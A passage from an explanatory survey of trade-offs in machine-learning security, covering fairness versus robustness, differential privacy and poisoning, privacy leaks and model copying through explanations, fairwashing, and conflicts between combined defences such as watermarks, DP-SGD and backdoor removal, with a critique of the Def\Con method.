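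They had more success with "remargin", which trains the model against larger changes for the classes that attackers can flip most easily. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10. The two reweighting rows differ because the Xu team's version adjusts separate weights for ordinary errors and for answers that flip under attack.

| Training | Average | Worst class | Average under attack | Worst class under attack |
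|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| Older reweighting method | 19.2% | 28.3% | 58.2% | 80.1% |
| Xu team's reweighting | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Remargin | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Xu team's reweighting and remargin | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Combining the two methods cut the worst class's error under attack by 13 points and raised average ordinary error by only 1.5 points. On photographs of house numbers, the combination improved all four figures. This is a favourable trade-off, but an attacker could still fool the CIFAR-10 model on about seven in ten images of its weakest class. *GF-Score* (2026) lists several later methods, including some that adjust the strength of the training attack for each class and one that directly optimises for the worst class.

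### Fair or private training can make evasion easier

Making a model fairer can also make it less robust. In the bell-curve example, equalising the errors moved the cut-off towards the compact class and raised the average error under attack from 15.1% to 17.1%. Tran and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the fair cut-off is closer to the data, on average, than any other cut-off between the two means. They report the same conflict in image networks, with several fairness methods. They define fairness as equal error rates, so the result may not hold for demographic parity.

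The evidence on differential privacy is mixed. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) tested private and ordinary models against many attacks and found the private ones less robust. It also found that badly chosen DP-SGD settings can cause gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become useless to an attacker. Gradient-based attacks then fail, which makes the model look safer than it is.

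Bu and Zhang (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and attacked CIFAR-10 models with changes to the images of up to 2/255.

| Training | Learning rate | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 2 | 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
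| Private, ε = 2 | 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 1/16 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | 1/2 | 94.6% | 55.9% |

Both private models have the same privacy guarantee, yet their accuracy under attack differs by 54 points. A developer who tuned the private model only for accuracy on ordinary images would pick the less robust one. This could explain why some researchers find that privacy harms robustness. When each kind of model uses its most robust setting, the private one is slightly more accurate under attack but about five points less accurate on ordinary images.

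Gradient masking remains a concern because the attack in this table uses gradients. A fair test would tune private and ordinary models separately for robustness, then attack each model with and without gradients, at several strengths. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to treat the training settings as the main influence on robustness and to assume nothing about the effect of privacy itself.

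Bu and Zhang also use the same two bell curves to give a theoretical reason why privacy might improve robustness. In ordinary training, the spread-out class has more large errors, so it pulls the cut-off towards the compact class. Clipping gives every record an equal pull, which can leave the cut-off near the robust position. But the model then makes more errors on the spread-out class. In this example, privacy improves robustness through clipping, which can also make DP-SGD unfair to small groups.

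### Poisoning: removing outliers

A filter that removes outliers to stop poisoning can also delete genuine records from a minority group. Duddu and colleagues cite work in which such filters flagged minority records too often, and flagged more of them as the dataset grew.

Suppose the bank has 500,000 loans, 10,000 of them to members of an ethnic minority, and its filter deletes 2% of all records. If the filter is five times as likely to flag a minority record, it deletes about 9% of the minority's loans and under 2% of the rest. The model needs those minority records to serve the group well, and they are probably the least typical ones, which are the hardest to replace.

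Deleting outliers also doesn't solve the privacy problem. The people most exposed to membership inference are usually outliers, so removing their records protects them. But in experiments the survey cites, a model retrained without those records memorised others, which then became easier to identify. For example, a self-employed borrower with an irregular income may be the least extreme of five similar cases. If the filter removes the other four, that borrower becomes the new outlier. In the experiments, changing the size of the dataset or the model did not keep other records from becoming easier to identify, and retraining also exposed new people to attribute inference.

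A bank that uses a filter should therefore check how many records the filter deletes from each group, and repeat its membership inference test after retraining. The bank could also have someone review flagged minority records before deleting them, which is practical for about 900 loans.

### Poisoning: differential privacy

Differential privacy should help against poisoning because it limits the influence of every record, including poisoned ones, and in some tests it has. In a 2021 study that the survey cites, Jagielski and Oprea attributed the improvement to the choice of clipping limit and noise level. If they are right, a smaller ε does not by itself mean better protection against poisoning, and a developer might get much of the benefit from clipping without any formal privacy guarantee.

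The guarantee itself covers only a few poisoned records. Suppose a private procedure $M$, run on honest data $D$, gives an answer in some set $B$ of bad answers with probability at most $\beta$. An attacker changes $k$ records, which produces the dataset $D'$. Applying the definition of differential privacy once for each changed record, with δ = 0, gives

$$\Pr[M(D')\in B]\ \le\ e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in B]\ \le\ e^{k\varepsilon}\beta$$

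If a model trained with ε = 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a bad answer, changing five training records can raise that chance to at most 0.015%, and changing ten can raise it to at most 2.2%. With 14 changed records, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Attackers in poisoning experiments may control a tenth of the data, so any protection at that scale comes from how the training behaves in practice.

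### When robustness and privacy are nearly the same

The inequality shows that a private procedure is robust to a few changed records. Two 2023 papers prove strong results in the opposite direction: *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, by Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, and *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, by Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues. Both start with a robust estimator, a calculation whose result changes only slightly when someone alters a few records arbitrarily.

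The basic construction is short. For each possible answer $t$, let $s(D,t)$ be the smallest number of records that someone would have to change in $D$ to make the robust estimator return $t$. Then choose an answer at random, with

$$\Pr[M(D)=t]\ \propto\ e^{-\varepsilon\,s(D,t)/2}$$

Changing one record changes each $s(D,t)$ by at most one, so it changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The weight shown contributes a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, and the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to one contributes another. The procedure is therefore ε-differentially private. It is also accurate, because a robust estimator returns a distant answer only after many records change, so the procedure is very unlikely to choose such an answer.

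Median income is a good example. If the bank's median borrower earns €40,000 and 1,500 borrowers earn between €40,000 and €41,000, someone would have to change about 1,500 records to move the median to €41,000, so the procedure will almost never return that figure. The construction does not work for the mean, which is not robust because an attacker can move it as far as they like with one fake income.

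Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou conclude that, when estimating only a few quantities, the best possible error under ε-differential privacy is essentially the same as when an attacker can corrupt about 1/ε records. Hopkins and colleagues cover many problems that involve estimating more quantities. Computing $s(D,t)$ can be extremely slow, but Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some cases, such as the mean of data that follow a bell curve. These methods still do not apply to neural networks, because standard training does not start with a robust estimator of this kind.

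### Why the theorems and experiments disagree

These theorems don't contradict the experiments with adversarial training. The theorems concern changes to the training data, while adversarial training defends against evasion, which changes an input after training. A model can resist either kind of change without resisting the other.

| Property | What changes | Size of the change | What must stay stable |
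|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | One training record | Any | The probability of every possible model |
| Robustness to poisoning | A few training records | Any | The model or estimate |
| Robustness to evasion | One new input | Small | The model's answer for that input |

The properties in the first two rows are similar, so one can produce the other. Evasion has less in common with them. In practice, developers train a model to resist evasion by making it depend more on its training records, which differential privacy is meant to prevent.

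A method from 2019 by Lecuyer and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse these properties. They applied the mathematics of differential privacy to the pixels of an input instead of the records in a dataset. The model adds random noise to each image and averages its scores over many noisy copies. If $p_1$ is the average score of the top class, $p_2$ that of the runner-up, and the noise hides any change up to the chosen size with parameters ε and δ, no such change can alter the answer when

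$$p_1\ >\ e^{2\varepsilon}\,p_2+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the top score must be at least about 2.7 times the runner-up's, so scores of 0.75 and 0.25 qualify. Meeting this condition certifies robustness to evasion but does not protect the training records. Song and colleagues tested membership inference on a model trained this way and found that it leaked more about its training records than an ordinary model did.

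### Training across several organisations

The theorems also assume that one trusted party holds all the data and adds the noise. Hospitals often cannot pool their patients' records, so they may train a shared model by exchanging only parameter updates. Any hospital might send harmful updates or try to learn about another's patients from the updates it receives.

The usual defence against harmful updates is a robust aggregator, a rule that discards or limits updates that differ too much from the rest. To protect patients' privacy without relying on a trusted party, each hospital adds noise to its own updates before sending them. This noise makes an attacker harder to spot. If honest updates normally differ by about one unit, a malicious one five units away stands out, but not once every hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of ten.

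In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah and colleagues showed that better engineering cannot remove this problem entirely. They proved a lower limit on the error of any method that tolerates a share of malicious participants and keeps each honest participant's data differentially private from all the others. They also designed a method that essentially reaches this limit. Hospitals that want more privacy or robustness must therefore accept a less accurate model or find more data.

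In *On the Conflict Between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2025) proved that, even without privacy noise, the two most common types of robust aggregator cannot eliminate the risk of manipulation without also preventing participants from learning from each other. A hospital benefits from collaboration only if other hospitals' updates can change its model, and an attacker can use such updates to manipulate it. In their experiments, attackers caused wrong medical diagnoses and made self-driving cars miss turns.

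Raynal and Troncoso conclude that these aggregators are unsuitable where errors can cause physical harm. This standard is strict because hospitals accept some risk from every tool they use, and the proof does not show that the risk is large in every collaboration. But the proof does mean that an aggregator cannot replace trust between participants, so hospitals should know who is in the group, and each should test every new version of the shared model on its own patient data before using it.

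## Does explaining a model's decisions expose its data?

An explanation can expose the model's data, but how much it exposes depends on the kind of explanation and on what else an attacker knows. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who earns €28,000 and owes €20,000. The bank could explain the refusal in three ways.

| Explanation | What the applicant receives | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
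| Feature scores | A number for each detail on the form, with debt counting most against the applicant | Whether a record was in the training data, and the applicant's own details |
| Influential records | The five past loans that most affected the decision | Past borrowers' records |
| Counterfactual | "With debts of €14,000, we would have approved the loan" | Where the decision boundary lies, which helps someone copy the model |

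*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of such attacks. It finds that no kind of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

### Feature scores

The simplest feature score is a gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if that feature changed slightly. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, and far from the boundary a small change makes little difference. A past borrower's scores therefore tend to be small, while a new person's are more often large and uneven. An attacker can submit someone's record, measure how widely the scores $\phi_i$ spread around their mean $\bar\phi$, and guess that the record was in the training data if

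$$\sum_{i}\big(\phi_i-\bar\phi\big)^2\ \le\ \tau$$

The attacker sets the threshold $\tau$ using shadow models. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested this on six datasets in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*.

| Dataset | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Did the attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping habits | 100 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
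| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 2 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census income | 2 | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack worked only on overfitted models, and not on all of them. It failed on the images because the gradients varied so much from one picture to the next. The bank's model, with two classes and fairly few features, looks most like the last two rows. The scores did not help an attacker who already knew the model's loss on each record. They matter more when a service returns a decision and an explanation but not the model's confidence.

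Newer attacks do work on images. Oksuz and colleagues describe a 2024 attack that alters the regions an explanation marks as most or least important and measures how much the model's confidence falls. On CIFAR-100, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images. But a version without explanations also did well, so the explanations account for only part of this success.

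In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods and reported up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work. That figure needs caution because, with the usual set-up, their attack identified between 0.07% and 0.52% of training images at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is not far from guessing. The attack improved when they trained it on "new" images from a different source, so it may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. Their attacker also started with some of the real training records.

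Feature scores can also expose the applicant, whose record was never in the training data. A Shapley value is a popular score that divides the prediction among the features. In a linear model with independent features, it is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ the applicant's value and $\bar x_i$ the average value. Suppose each €1,000 of debt lowers the credit score by 0.02 and the average debt is €12,000. If the report shows −0.16 for debt, anyone who obtains it and knows the weights can work out that the applicant owes €20,000. Real services use more complicated models and approximate scores, but Oksuz and colleagues cite a similar attack that recovered customers' details from explanation services run by Google, Microsoft and IBM. They also cite attacks that inferred race or sex from explanations even though the model never used either, because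 other features were correlated with them. The bank should therefore protect explanation reports as carefully as the applications themselves.

### Influential records

Explanations that show the most influential training records leak data most directly, because they consist of training data. To find these records, a bank retrains its model without each past loan in turn and measures how much the model's error on the applicant's case changes. A past borrower's own record often has a large effect on the model's answer for that borrower, so an attacker who submits the record may get it back in the explanation, which proves that it was in the training data.

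Shokri and colleagues tested whether explanations expose training data, using simple models trained on about 2,000 records each. When they explained the model's decision about a training record by showing the five most influential records, that record was itself among the five for 63% of the hospital records and 21% of the census records.

| Dataset | Group | Share of data | Records that appeared in their own explanations |
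|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | White | 75% | 62% |
| Hospital | Black | 19% | 66% |
| Hospital | Asian American | 0.6% | 70% |
| Hospital | Under 10 years old | 0.2% | 100% |
| Census | White | 86% | 21% |
| Census | Black | 10% | 16% |
| Census | Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 40% |
| Census | Under 20 years old | 5% | 1% |

Most small groups were more exposed, although some of these groups had only a few records. Young people in the census data were the clearest exception. Almost none of them earned over $50,000, so the model could predict their income from age alone and did not depend on any one record. Exposure seems to depend on both group size and how hard a person is to predict.

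An attacker can also try to recover the whole dataset. Shokri and colleagues tried this by choosing queries on which the records they had already found had no influence. They recovered 1,790 of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, but only 4% to 5% of the hospital and census records. A second method, requesting explanations for records already recovered, worked better on the hospital and census data. The bank could use influential records internally to find errors in its data, but it should not show them to applicants.

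### Counterfactuals and copying

If $B$ is the bank's model, $x_0$ the application and $y$ the answer the applicant wants, the usual method finds the counterfactual

$$c(x_0)=\arg\min_{c}\ L\big(B(c),\,y\big)+|c-x_0|$$

The first term is small when the changed application $c$ gets the answer $y$, and the second term keeps the changes small. Each explanation therefore gives an attacker two similar applications on opposite sides of the decision boundary. With enough such pairs, the attacker can trace the boundary and train a copy of the model.

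*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) reports attacks of this kind on three models. The attacker had similar data but did not know the target's design, so they tried five designs and kept the best copy. The table gives each copy's fidelity to the original.

| Dataset | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Decisions only, without counterfactuals |
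|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 89% | 92% | 95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending | 88% | 91% | 92% | 85% (1,192 queries) |
| Credit card default | 97% | 98% | 98% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The last column probably exaggerates the advantage of counterfactuals, because the copies trained on decisions alone had apparently learned very little. The census copy was 76.1% accurate, almost exactly what a model would score by predicting a low income for everyone. The credit card copy was 77.9% accurate, which a model could also score by always giving the more common answer. The Amulet team, by contrast, copied a census model with 99% fidelity without any explanations. When the attacker knew nothing about how the census data were distributed, counterfactuals gave a fidelity of only 84% to 86%, not much better than always predicting a low income.

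Even so, a few hundred queries is a small number, and later attacks are stronger. Oksuz and colleagues describe one from 2025 that uses exact counterfactuals to rebuild decision trees perfectly. Gradients can reveal just as much. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so one query is enough to copy them. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, ten queries that returned gradients were enough to make a copy with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

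Monitoring queries does little to stop an attack this small. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that the queries look like those of ordinary customers and that an attacker can spread them over several accounts.

A copy can closely match the original model without being equivalent to it. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied models trained on census data, then made thousands of slightly different versions of each copy by randomly switching off a few neurons. On the income task, some versions that closely matched the original gave a different answer from the main copy for 8% to 10% of people. A thief might therefore get a model that performs well on average but treats many individuals differently.

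Counterfactuals can also reveal who was in the training data, since training records tend to lie further from the model's decision boundary. In the attack's best result cited by Oksuz and colleagues, on home loan data, it found 5.1% of training records at a false alarm rate of 1%. In several other tests, it was close to guessing.

### Explanations that make an unfair model look fair

A dishonest bank can use explanations to hide discrimination. Aïvodji and colleagues describe "fairwashing", in which the owner of an unfair model trains many simple models to imitate it, picks one that treats groups equally, and presents it as the explanation.

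Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them from an ethnic minority. The bank refuses 40 of those 100 (40%) and 180 of the other 900 (20%). A simple model that approves 20 of the 40 refused minority applicants, and otherwise copies every decision, refuses 20% of each group. It agrees with the bank's model in 98% of cases, so it looks like a faithful explanation, but the 20 applicants it gets wrong are the people the bank may have discriminated against.

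Another trick works against LIME, a common attribution method that tests the model on many altered versions of an application. Many of these versions do not resemble any real application. Shokri and colleagues cite a 2020 demonstration that a model's owner can detect these queries and give them fair-looking answers, while the model still discriminates against real applicants.

The same weakness may explain why LIME seems private. Membership inference using LIME's scores did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspect this is because LIME tests the model on unrealistic inputs and so misses what the model has memorised. If they are right, LIME's explanations are private partly because they are inaccurate. The test was small, though, and the gradient attack used for comparison worked on only one of the two datasets.

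Explanations are therefore useful for finding possible unfairness but cannot rule it out. An explanation may give ethnicity a score of zero even though the model relies on postcode, which can stand in for ethnicity. Baltz and colleagues found that models which imitate the original about equally well can differ in how fairly they treat groups, so even an honest bank can mislead a regulator by using one to explain its decisions. A regulator should compare the real model's decisions and errors across groups, and use explanations only to investigate the differences.

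### What the remedies cost

Training the model with differential privacy gives past borrowers the strongest protection. The guarantee holds however many explanations the bank issues, as long as it computes them from the private model alone. It does not cover explanation methods that go back to the original data, such as those that identify influential records, and it does not protect the applicant's own details or prevent copying of the model. Private training also makes the model less accurate. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, found that stronger privacy for the model lowers the quality of its explanations, because the noise makes the decision boundary more erratic.

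Patel and colleagues also designed private explanations for methods that consult a dataset. For an applicant $z$, the bank looks for the feature scores $\phi$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in X}\alpha\big(\|x-z\|\big)\,\big(\phi^{\top}(x-z)-f(x)\big)^2$$

Here $X$ is a set of $m$ reference records, $f$ is the model, and $\alpha$ gives more weight to records similar to the applicant's. The program improves $\phi$ step by step and adds noise at each step. Every new explanation uses some of the privacy budget, so the method reuses earlier ones:

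- If a new applicant is very similar to an earlier one, the bank gives both the same explanation, which uses no extra budget. It reuses only explanations that it computed afresh, so that errors do not build up.
- Otherwise, the program starts from the earlier explanation that fits best and needs fewer steps.
- Once the budget runs out, the program bases new explanations on the old ones and no longer consults the data.

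Stopping early also saves privacy budget. In an example with 100 million records, cutting the number of steps from 10,000 to 1,000 uses about a third of the budget and raises the limit on the error only from 0.19 to 0.22. The drawback of reusing explanations is that some applicants receive reasons worked out for someone else, and later applicants receive approximations of approximations. Two similar applicants can also fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and a shared explanation may then suit neither.

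Like private training, private explanations may serve small groups worse, because the formula relies on similar records. If 2,000 records resemble a typical applicant and 20 resemble an unusual one, the signal for the unusual applicant is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise. This is a prediction from the formula, not a measured result. Shokri and colleagues raise a similar concern about influential records, that minorities may have to accept either more exposure or poorer explanations.

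A less demanding option is to alter an explanation's scores before releasing them. Ben Hmida and colleagues limited extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added noise. They report that their defences cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness below 3.3%. But they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so giving every applicant the same scores would count as perfectly useful. The method also has no formal guarantee, and small changes to explanations do not reliably stop attackers from copying the model. In one test that Oksuz and colleagues cite, such changes altered the stolen model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

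The bank could instead use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules. This model would need no separate explanation, so the bank would have no opportunity to present a false one. Ben Hmida and colleagues note that such models may be less accurate on complex tasks. The loss in accuracy may be small for loan applications with a few dozen features, and the bank can measure it by training both kinds of model. But a readable model is easy to copy and can still leak data. If a rule applies to only one past borrower, publishing it reveals something about that person.

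### What a legal duty to explain requires

The EU and US duties described earlier require a bank to give an applicant the main reasons for a decision, but not to publish the model, show other borrowers' records or answer unlimited "what if" questions. In the Austrian credit case, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. It suggested that a company could instead state how much the result would have changed if the person's details had been different, which is close to a counterfactual.

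A bank cannot refuse to explain a model's decision just because the explanation might reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The court held that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

This leaves the bank some room to limit leaks. It can give a few reasons in words, perhaps with one rounded counterfactual, and withhold the exact scores. It can also explain only real decisions about applicants whose identity it has checked, which makes it much harder for an attacker to collect hundreds of explanations through false accounts. But rounding should not make the counterfactual false. If the bank tells the applicant that debts of €14,000 would have been low enough, that should still be true when the applicant pays off €6,000 and applies again.

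## Which defences can be combined on one model?

A bank can put many pairs of defences on one model and both will keep working. In other pairs, one defence undoes the other, even though each works well alone.

### Ownership marks with adversarial training or DP-SGD

Szyller and Asokan trained more than 1,000 image models to see whether three ways of proving ownership still work alongside adversarial training or DP-SGD:

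- For a backdoor watermark, the owner trains the model to give planted labels to 100 unrelated images.
- For radioactive data, a kind of data watermark, the owner slightly alters a tenth of the training images. A model trained on them later has a lower loss on the altered images than on the originals, and the score is the difference.
- Dataset inference is a fingerprint. It measures how far the owner's training records lie from the suspect model's decision boundary, because a copy tends to inherit this pattern.

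A pair of defences counted as conflicting if it lost more than 10 points of ordinary accuracy or accuracy under attack, or more than 30 points of watermark accuracy, compared with each defence alone. A radioactive-data score below 0.01 also counted as a conflict. DP-SGD used ε = 3.

| Mark | Images | Mark alone | Mark with DP-SGD | Mark with adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, without and with the mark |
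|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark | Digits | 97% | 36% | 99% | 95%, 88% |
| Backdoor watermark | Clothing | 99% | 30% | 99% | 69%, 51% |
| Backdoor watermark | CIFAR-10 | 97% | 12% | 97% | 82%, 65% |
| Radioactive data | Digits | 0.284 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 95%, 95% |
| Radioactive data | Clothing | 0.191 | 0.11 | 0.000 | 69%, 69% |
| Radioactive data | CIFAR-10 | 0.202 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 82%, 81% |

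Three of the six pairs conflicted, but dataset inference kept working in every case. DP-SGD interferes with planted labels because it limits the effect of each record, and a model can learn those labels only by memorising a few odd images. Radioactive images survive DP-SGD better because they all push the model in the same direction. But adversarial training erases them because they resemble the altered images it teaches the model to resist.

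The backdoor watermark conflicted with adversarial training. The watermark survived, but the model became easier to attack. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the model represents the marked images much like ordinary ones. Because the marked images have random labels, an attacker would then more easily find a small change that flips the model's answer.

Whether DP-SGD really destroys the backdoor watermark depends on how much proof an owner needs. If $D_T$ is the set of marked images, $m$ the number of classes and $e$ the share of marked images on which the suspect model does not give the planted label, the chance that a model guessing at random does at least as well is

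$$V=\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor e|D_T|\rfloor}\binom{|D_T|}{i}\Big(\frac{m-1}{m}\Big)^{i}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\Big)^{|D_T|-i}$$

With 100 marked images and ten classes, a model guessing at random gets about ten planted labels right. By this formula, it would get 30 or more right about once in 40 million tries. The weakened watermark on the clothing images would still be strong evidence against someone who took the model unchanged, but it leaves less margin if the thief trains a copy or tries to remove the mark. On CIFAR-10, the model got only 12 planted labels right. Random guessing would do at least as well about 30% of the time, so the mark is not useful evidence of theft. That model was also only 38% accurate, compared with 92% for the undefended one. Szyller and Asokan don't count this loss of accuracy as a conflict because DP-SGD alone caused it.

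Dataset inference can lead to false accusations of copying a model, even though it looks like the safe choice. Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 into two random halves and trained a separate model on each. The test wrongly identified one model as a copy of the other, with a p-value of $10^{-12}$. Two banks that lend to similar customers could face the same problem.

### Attempts to resolve the conflicts

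Szyller and Asokan first tried weaker settings. Weaker adversarial training ended the conflict with the backdoor watermark on the clothing images but not on CIFAR-10. It also protected only against smaller changes. Marking fewer images made the model more robust but weakened the proof of ownership. Raising ε never brought watermark accuracy above 50%. Szyller and Asokan conclude that no "sweet spot" suits both defences.

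The researchers then trained the model on the marked images separately, without the other defence. This worked well with DP-SGD, where watermark accuracy returned to 97% on the digits and 99% on the clothing images, and rose from 12% to 67% on CIFAR-10. They question whether such a model is still differentially private. The guarantee for customers' records should hold if the marked images are unrelated to them, because the extra training then uses only those images and the current parameters.

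Separate training did not help with adversarial training. Accuracy under attack stayed at 51% on the clothing images and rose only from 65% to 69% on CIFAR-10. The radioactive marks remained undetectable.

Different companies may also add these defences without telling each other. A data supplier might sell a bank radioactive data, which carries the supplier's mark, and the bank might then erase that mark through adversarial training. A company that trains the model for the bank might add a watermark that makes the model easier to attack. Szyller and Asokan recommend that suppliers state which training methods erase their marks.

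### Two causes of conflict

In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu and colleagues give two causes of conflict between defences. A later defence may remove a weakness in the model that an earlier one relies on. For example, a backdoor watermark relies on memorisation, which DP-SGD suppresses. A later defence may also overwrite the earlier one's changes. If a developer trains a model to be fair and then retrains it for another purpose, the model may lose much of its fairness.

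These causes do not explain all of Szyller and Asokan's results. When they combined backdoor watermarks with adversarial training, the watermark stayed above 95% and robustness fell. Duddu and colleagues attribute this conflict to the first cause and state instead that adversarial training makes the watermark ineffective. The experiments show that an earlier defence can also create a weakness that a later one fails to remove.

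### Def\Con's four questions

Testing every pair is expensive, so Duddu and colleagues turned the two causes into a method called Def\Con, which needs no experiments. It distinguishes between global changes, which affect the whole model or every training record, and local changes, which affect only particular records or answers. For two defences in the order in which a developer applies them, it asks:

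1. Do both act at the same stage of the pipeline? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defence make a global change? If so, they conflict, because it will overwrite the earlier one. If not, they are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness, such as a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
4. Does the later defence reduce that weakness, either on purpose or as a side effect? If so, they conflict. If not, they are compatible.

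A developer might add a backdoor watermark to the training data and later fine-tune the model on clean data to remove poisoning. These defences act at different stages, but the watermark relies on a backdoor and fine-tuning removes backdoors, so Def\Con predicts a conflict. In the experiment on the clothing images, watermark accuracy fell from 99.9% to 10.2%, about the same as for a model without the watermark.

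This conflict was inevitable because the watermark and the attacker's backdoor used the same white square, so fine-tuning could not weaken the backdoor without also weakening the watermark. The attack's success rate was also 10.2%, since both figures measured the same thing.

Suppose the developer uses adversarial training and adds a watermark to the finished model's answers. To add the watermark, the service deliberately changes 0.2% of its answers, and a thief who trains a copy on them also copies the changes. Adversarial training does not rely on a weakness, so Def\Con classes the two defences as compatible. In the experiment, copies reproduced all the changed answers for the clothing images and 81% for the faces, compared with 78% without adversarial training. The original models also kept their robustness.

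### How often Def\Con is right

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con's answers with eight results from earlier papers and with their own experiments on 30 new pairs. Because most pairs are compatible, they report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs. For the eight earlier pairs, this is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{4}{5}+\frac{3}{3}\Big)=90\%$$

Under their baseline, two defences count as compatible whenever they act at different stages. The table adds an even simpler rule, under which every pair counts as compatible.

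| Method | Pairs | Compatible pairs right | Conflicts right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Def\Con | 8 earlier | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| Def\Con | 30 new | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| Def\Con, after tuning the defences | 30 new | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |
| Different stages | 8 earlier | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| Different stages | 30 new | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |
| Always "compatible" | 30 new | 22 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 50% |

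The paper reports 18 correct answers out of 30 for the baseline, but the paper's own breakdown and a recount of the results both give 16. The baseline is weak on either count, because calling every pair compatible does better. Def\Con gets five more pairs right than that simpler rule.

The eight earlier pairs are not an independent test, because Duddu and colleagues refined the method using the earlier literature, and six of the eight results come from Szyller and Asokan's paper. Def\Con also gives the right answer for adversarial training and the backdoor watermark, but for the wrong reason. It is wrong about radioactive data and DP-SGD because it treats radioactive marks like backdoors, which DP-SGD does suppress. Whether two defences can be combined can therefore depend on the version of a defence as well as its type.

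Another of the eight answers depends on a doubtful label. It concerns a fairness method and a privacy method that both act before training, and that earlier work had combined successfully. Duddu and colleagues label both methods' changes as local, so Def\Con answers "compatible", which they count as correct. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe fairness and privacy methods at this stage as global, because such methods transform every record. With that label, Def\Con would answer "conflict", and its score would drop to six out of eight, or 80% balanced accuracy.

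The 30 new pairs are a fairer test, but they are mostly easy. In 17 of the 22 compatible pairs, at least one defence was an explanation, a fingerprint or a watermark added to answers, none of which changes the model. The five conflicts that Def\Con caught were all between a mark based on a backdoor and a method for removing backdoors. Def\Con missed the other three conflicts, which had different causes.

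Two of the compatible results also look odd. When the team watermarked the data before fairness training, the fairness gap on the face images fell to exactly zero in all five runs, compared with 10.9 points for fairness training alone. The model was still 79% accurate, and a perfect result every time is hard to believe. This may be because the team measured the gap on marked images, which all receive the same planted answer.

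The pairs left out of the experiments matter more to most developers than the tested ones. Eleven defences make 55 pairs. The team excluded seven pairs that combine defences with the same aim and ten in which both defences act during training, including adversarial training with DP-SGD, DP-SGD with fairness training, and adversarial training with fairness training. Def\Con's answer for all ten is "conflict", because the later defence would overwrite the earlier one. But developers can also train for both aims at once, so that answer does not rule out the combination. None of the 30 tested pairs reached a "conflict" answer through question 2, so the experiments do not show how well Def\Con predicts overwriting. One further pair, DP-SGD followed by pruning, seems to have been left out because of a counting error.

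There is even less evidence for data in tables, such as a bank's records. When Duddu and colleagues tried census data, only four of their eleven defences applied. They could test only two pairs, which combined explanations with either adversarial training or fairness training. Both pairs were compatible, as Def\Con predicted.

### The conflicts that Def\Con missed

| Defences, in order | What got worse | Alone | Combined | Best result after tuning |
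|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, pruning | Accuracy under attack, clothing | 76.6% | 46.0% | Still in conflict |
| Adversarial training, pruning | Accuracy under attack, faces | 37.4% | 0% | Still in conflict |
| Fairness training, fingerprint | Fingerprint's p-value, faces | Below 0.05 | 0.68 | Still in conflict |
| Data watermark, watermark on answers | Accuracy of watermark on answers, faces | 78.1% | 62.3% | 70.2% |

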